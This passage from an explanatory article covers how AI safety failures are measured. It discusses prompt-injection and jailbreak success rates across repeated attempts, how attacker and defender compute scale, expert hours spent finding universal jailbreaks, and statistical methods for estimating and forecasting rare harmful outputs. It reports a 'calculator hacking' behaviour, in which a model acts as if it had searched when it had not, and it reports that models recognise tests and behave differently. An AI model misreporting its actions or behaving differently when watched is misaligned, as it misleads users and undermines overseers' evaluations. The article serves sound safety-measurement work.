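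VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, which describes the new model's tests. In the graphical interface, safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. These percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14. If there were only 14 test cases, the true rates could be from about 49% to 95% without safeguards and 29% to 82% with them. The 0% rate in the coding test shows that attack success depends heavily on the agent's task.

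Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) compares attack success rates for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 with those for rival models. After 15 attempts, the success rate was 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All these rates depend on how Gray Swan, a security firm, decides that an attack has worked. The Opus 4.5 figures seem to come from a different Gray Swan test, so the fall from 33.6% to 2.0% does not measure progress.

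If attempts are independent, each additional attack attempt on Opus 5 raises the success rate by no more than the one before, because the most vulnerable cases tend to be broken first. Between the first and the fifteenth attempt, the rate rose by an average of 0.13 points per attempt. Another 85 attempts can therefore add at most about 11 points, which puts the rate after 100 attempts between 2% and 13%. Testing more cases would not show where in such a range the rate lies. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that $n$ attempts per case determine only the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^n$ over the cases, where $p$ is a case's success probability per attempt. Different distributions of $p$ can share these averages but give different success rates with more attempts.

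According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable to the same attacks. The result provides little evidence about whether new attacks would succeed.

Few developers publish comparable figures. VentureBeat compared safety documents and found that only Anthropic's included results for several attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, had a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services.

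### Attacker and defender computation

Attempts can differ greatly in the computation they require, so some researchers measure computation instead. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam, and needed no judge. For the one task with free-form answers, GPT-4o judged whether the model had answered a harmful question that it had refused before the attack.

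Larger models without safety training were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to attack. Success varied much more regularly with the attacker's budget, rising smoothly with computation for nearly every model and task.

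Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on successful attacks, in rounds, and tested them again after each round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. To compare the two sides, they held the success rate on the spam task at 2% and plotted the attacker's computation $A$ against the computation $D$ that the defender had spent on this training. On logarithmic scales, the points lay near straight lines, so

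$$A\propto D^{s}$$

where $s$ is the slope. It was below 1 for every model size. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only ten times as much.

A slope below 1 means that the attacker gains when both budgets grow by the same factor. Attacking may still take more computation overall, since the defender trains the model once while the attacker needs computation for each new input. Attacking larger models also required more computation for a given amount of defence, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. But these tests used the attack that the models had trained on, and the slopes were worse for the defender against new kinds of attack.

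*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The largest model had strong protection against an attack that needs a lot of computation, but it was nearly as vulnerable as the smallest to one that needs little. Its size therefore gives little extra protection against an attacker who can choose between the two.

### Expert hours

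Measuring only the computation an attack uses leaves out the time people spend devising it. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, try to defeat the safeguards of leading models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks, which override safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system tested. But finding one for biological misuse requests took 40 times longer on one model than on another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reported that the time had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

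This is probably the closest measure of how much effort an attack takes a skilled person. It is hard to reproduce, because it depends on who does the work and what they learned from earlier models. AISI found the increase only for certain models and kinds of request. Several hours is the time needed for the first success, and someone who obtains a universal jailbreak from its discoverer can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it.

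### From a rate to a daily count

Suppose that a model's answers violate a property at an average rate of one in a million, and that users send 100 million queries a day. The expected number of violations is

$$100{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}=100\text{ per day}$$

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication and lists independence between queries as an assumption. The expected number of violations doesn't depend on independence, but the spread around it does. With independent queries, about 95% of days would have between 80 and 120 violations. If most violations come from one prompt that occasionally spreads on social media, there might be none for weeks and then thousands in a day.

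The expected number of violations also differs from the chance of any violation. With a million queries a day, the expected number is one, but the chance of at least one is 63%.

At 100 million queries a day, a judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would report about 100,000 violations, and only about 100 of them would be real.

### Rates in ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI has published some measured rates of misbehaviour in actual use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. To forecast how often a new model would misbehave, they took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A GPT-5 model judged whether the reply fell into any of 20 categories of misbehaviour. After the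 release, the same judge examined real conversations with the new model, so they could compare the forecast with the actual rates.

One category was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. For GPT-5.4, released in 2026, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. At the measured rate, 100 million replies a day would include about 35,000 cases. This underestimate was their largest error, and they attribute most of it to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the tools behaved.

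Most forecasts were much closer, generally within a factor of two to five. Repeating the previous model's rates did about as well overall, but the simulation gave the better forecast for eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Using real conversations also avoids the problem that a language model, unlike an image classifier, may recognise a test and behave differently. A GPT-5.2 detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

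The measured rates cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic, since Williams and colleagues left out categories such as business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Their sample is also too small to detect very rare failures reliably. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

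Webb and colleagues faced the same problem with images and used multilevel splitting. For language models, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered model $q$ that gives harmful answers more often and then corrects for the alteration. With $k$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_k$ drawn from $q$, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{M(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(x,y_i)$$

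where $M(y\mid x)$ and $q(y\mid x)$ are the probabilities that each model gives to the answer. Suppose harmful answers have a total probability of 0.01% under the original model and 10% under the altered one, with the same ratio for each answer. Out of 500 draws from $q$, about 50 are harmful, and each counts as 0.001 of a violation. The estimate is $50\times0.001/500=0.01\%$, typically with an error of about 13%. Plain sampling with 500 draws would find nothing 95% of the time.

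In tests on small open models, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. The reference was 10,000 plain samples per request, which is too few to confirm the smallest estimates, one of which was $5\times10^{-12}$. If the altered model almost never produces some kind of harmful answer that the original does, the estimate will usually be too low, with no warning. The method also requires access to the model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates rare, severe resource consumption without access to the weights, for ten open models and two commercial ones.

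Wu and Hilton put the randomness in the prompts instead. They define low-probability estimation as the task of estimating

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[C(M(x))=1\right]$$

when this is too small for sampling. $D$ is a distribution over prompts and $C$ is a formal condition on the output. In their experiments, the model runs at temperature 0 and the condition is that its next token is one particular target, so there is no judge to make mistakes. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight artificial distributions of prompts, and chose targets with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They determined the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts. Even then, a target with a probability of one in a billion turns up only about four times, so its "true" value is quite uncertain.

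Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs. Two were forms of importance sampling, which search for prompts that produce the target. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), does not need such a prompt. It records the model's internal activations just before the output, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This gives $65{,}536^2$, or about 4.3 billion, artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

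Importance sampling did best, followed by QLD, and a simpler extrapolation barely beat guessing the same constant for every target. Wu and Hilton are still interested in QLD because it can work when nobody can find a violating input, as with the hash function. However, uncorrelated parts need not be independent, so QLD may combine them into some artificial activations that the model never produces.

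Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. That score is infinite when the estimate is zero, which importance sampling often returns for the rarest targets. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite and an estimator that applies multilevel splitting to the activations. Their estimator beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. QLD could score better when underestimates were penalized much more, as may be appropriate for catastrophic failures, because it tends to overestimate.

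### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst prompt will be among many thousands after testing only a few hundred. They start from $p(x)$, the probability that one answer to prompt $x$ is a violation, and convert it to a score:

$$\psi(x)=-\ln(-\ln p(x))$$

A higher probability gives a higher score. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. For many distributions, extreme value theory implies that the highest scores approximately follow a straight line,

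$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

with a negative slope $a$. Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Among $n$ prompts, the worst should score about as high as the level that a share $1/n$ of prompts exceed. Setting $S=1/n$ gives

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_n=\exp\left(-e^{-\psi_n}\right)$$

(Their paper prints the first formula with a minus sign before $b$, which doesn't follow from the line above it.)

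Under this model, multiplying the number of prompts by ten always multiplies $-\ln p_n$ by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a violation rate of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a rate of one in 10,000. Then $-\ln p_n$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so the factor is two thirds. The forecast violation rate is 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts, 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst of a million. A test that drew one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have shown no violation.

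The tests used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the worst probability among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from 2024. To save computation, $p(x)$ was usually the probability of one fixed harmful text, which needs neither sampling nor a judge. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual worst probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

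The average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues estimated $p(x)$ from repeated answers and counted an answer as a violation if it contained a certain keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were also higher, which leaves less room for large errors.

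The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in actual use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes how the forecast can fail when users send a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. For example, suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of a kind that causes a violation half the time. A test with 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case the line through the ten highest scores is fitted without them. Among 100 million queries a day, these prompts alone would cause about 5,000 violations.

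Angell and colleagues also use their importance-sampling estimates to forecast the risk from unseen prompts, and they report good accuracy. However, they randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into a test set and a deployment set, so almost all the unseen prompts would have been new wordings of requests already in the test set.

Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million queries requires extrapolating over five orders of magnitude, but Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most three. They think the line would extend further, but they also note that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* trains the model to make its failures easier to forecast. The method repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and penalises the model when the forecast from the test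 set misses the worst failures in the deployment set. The paper reports much more accurate forecasts with little or no loss of safety, though this training can't prepare a model for inputs that neither set contains.
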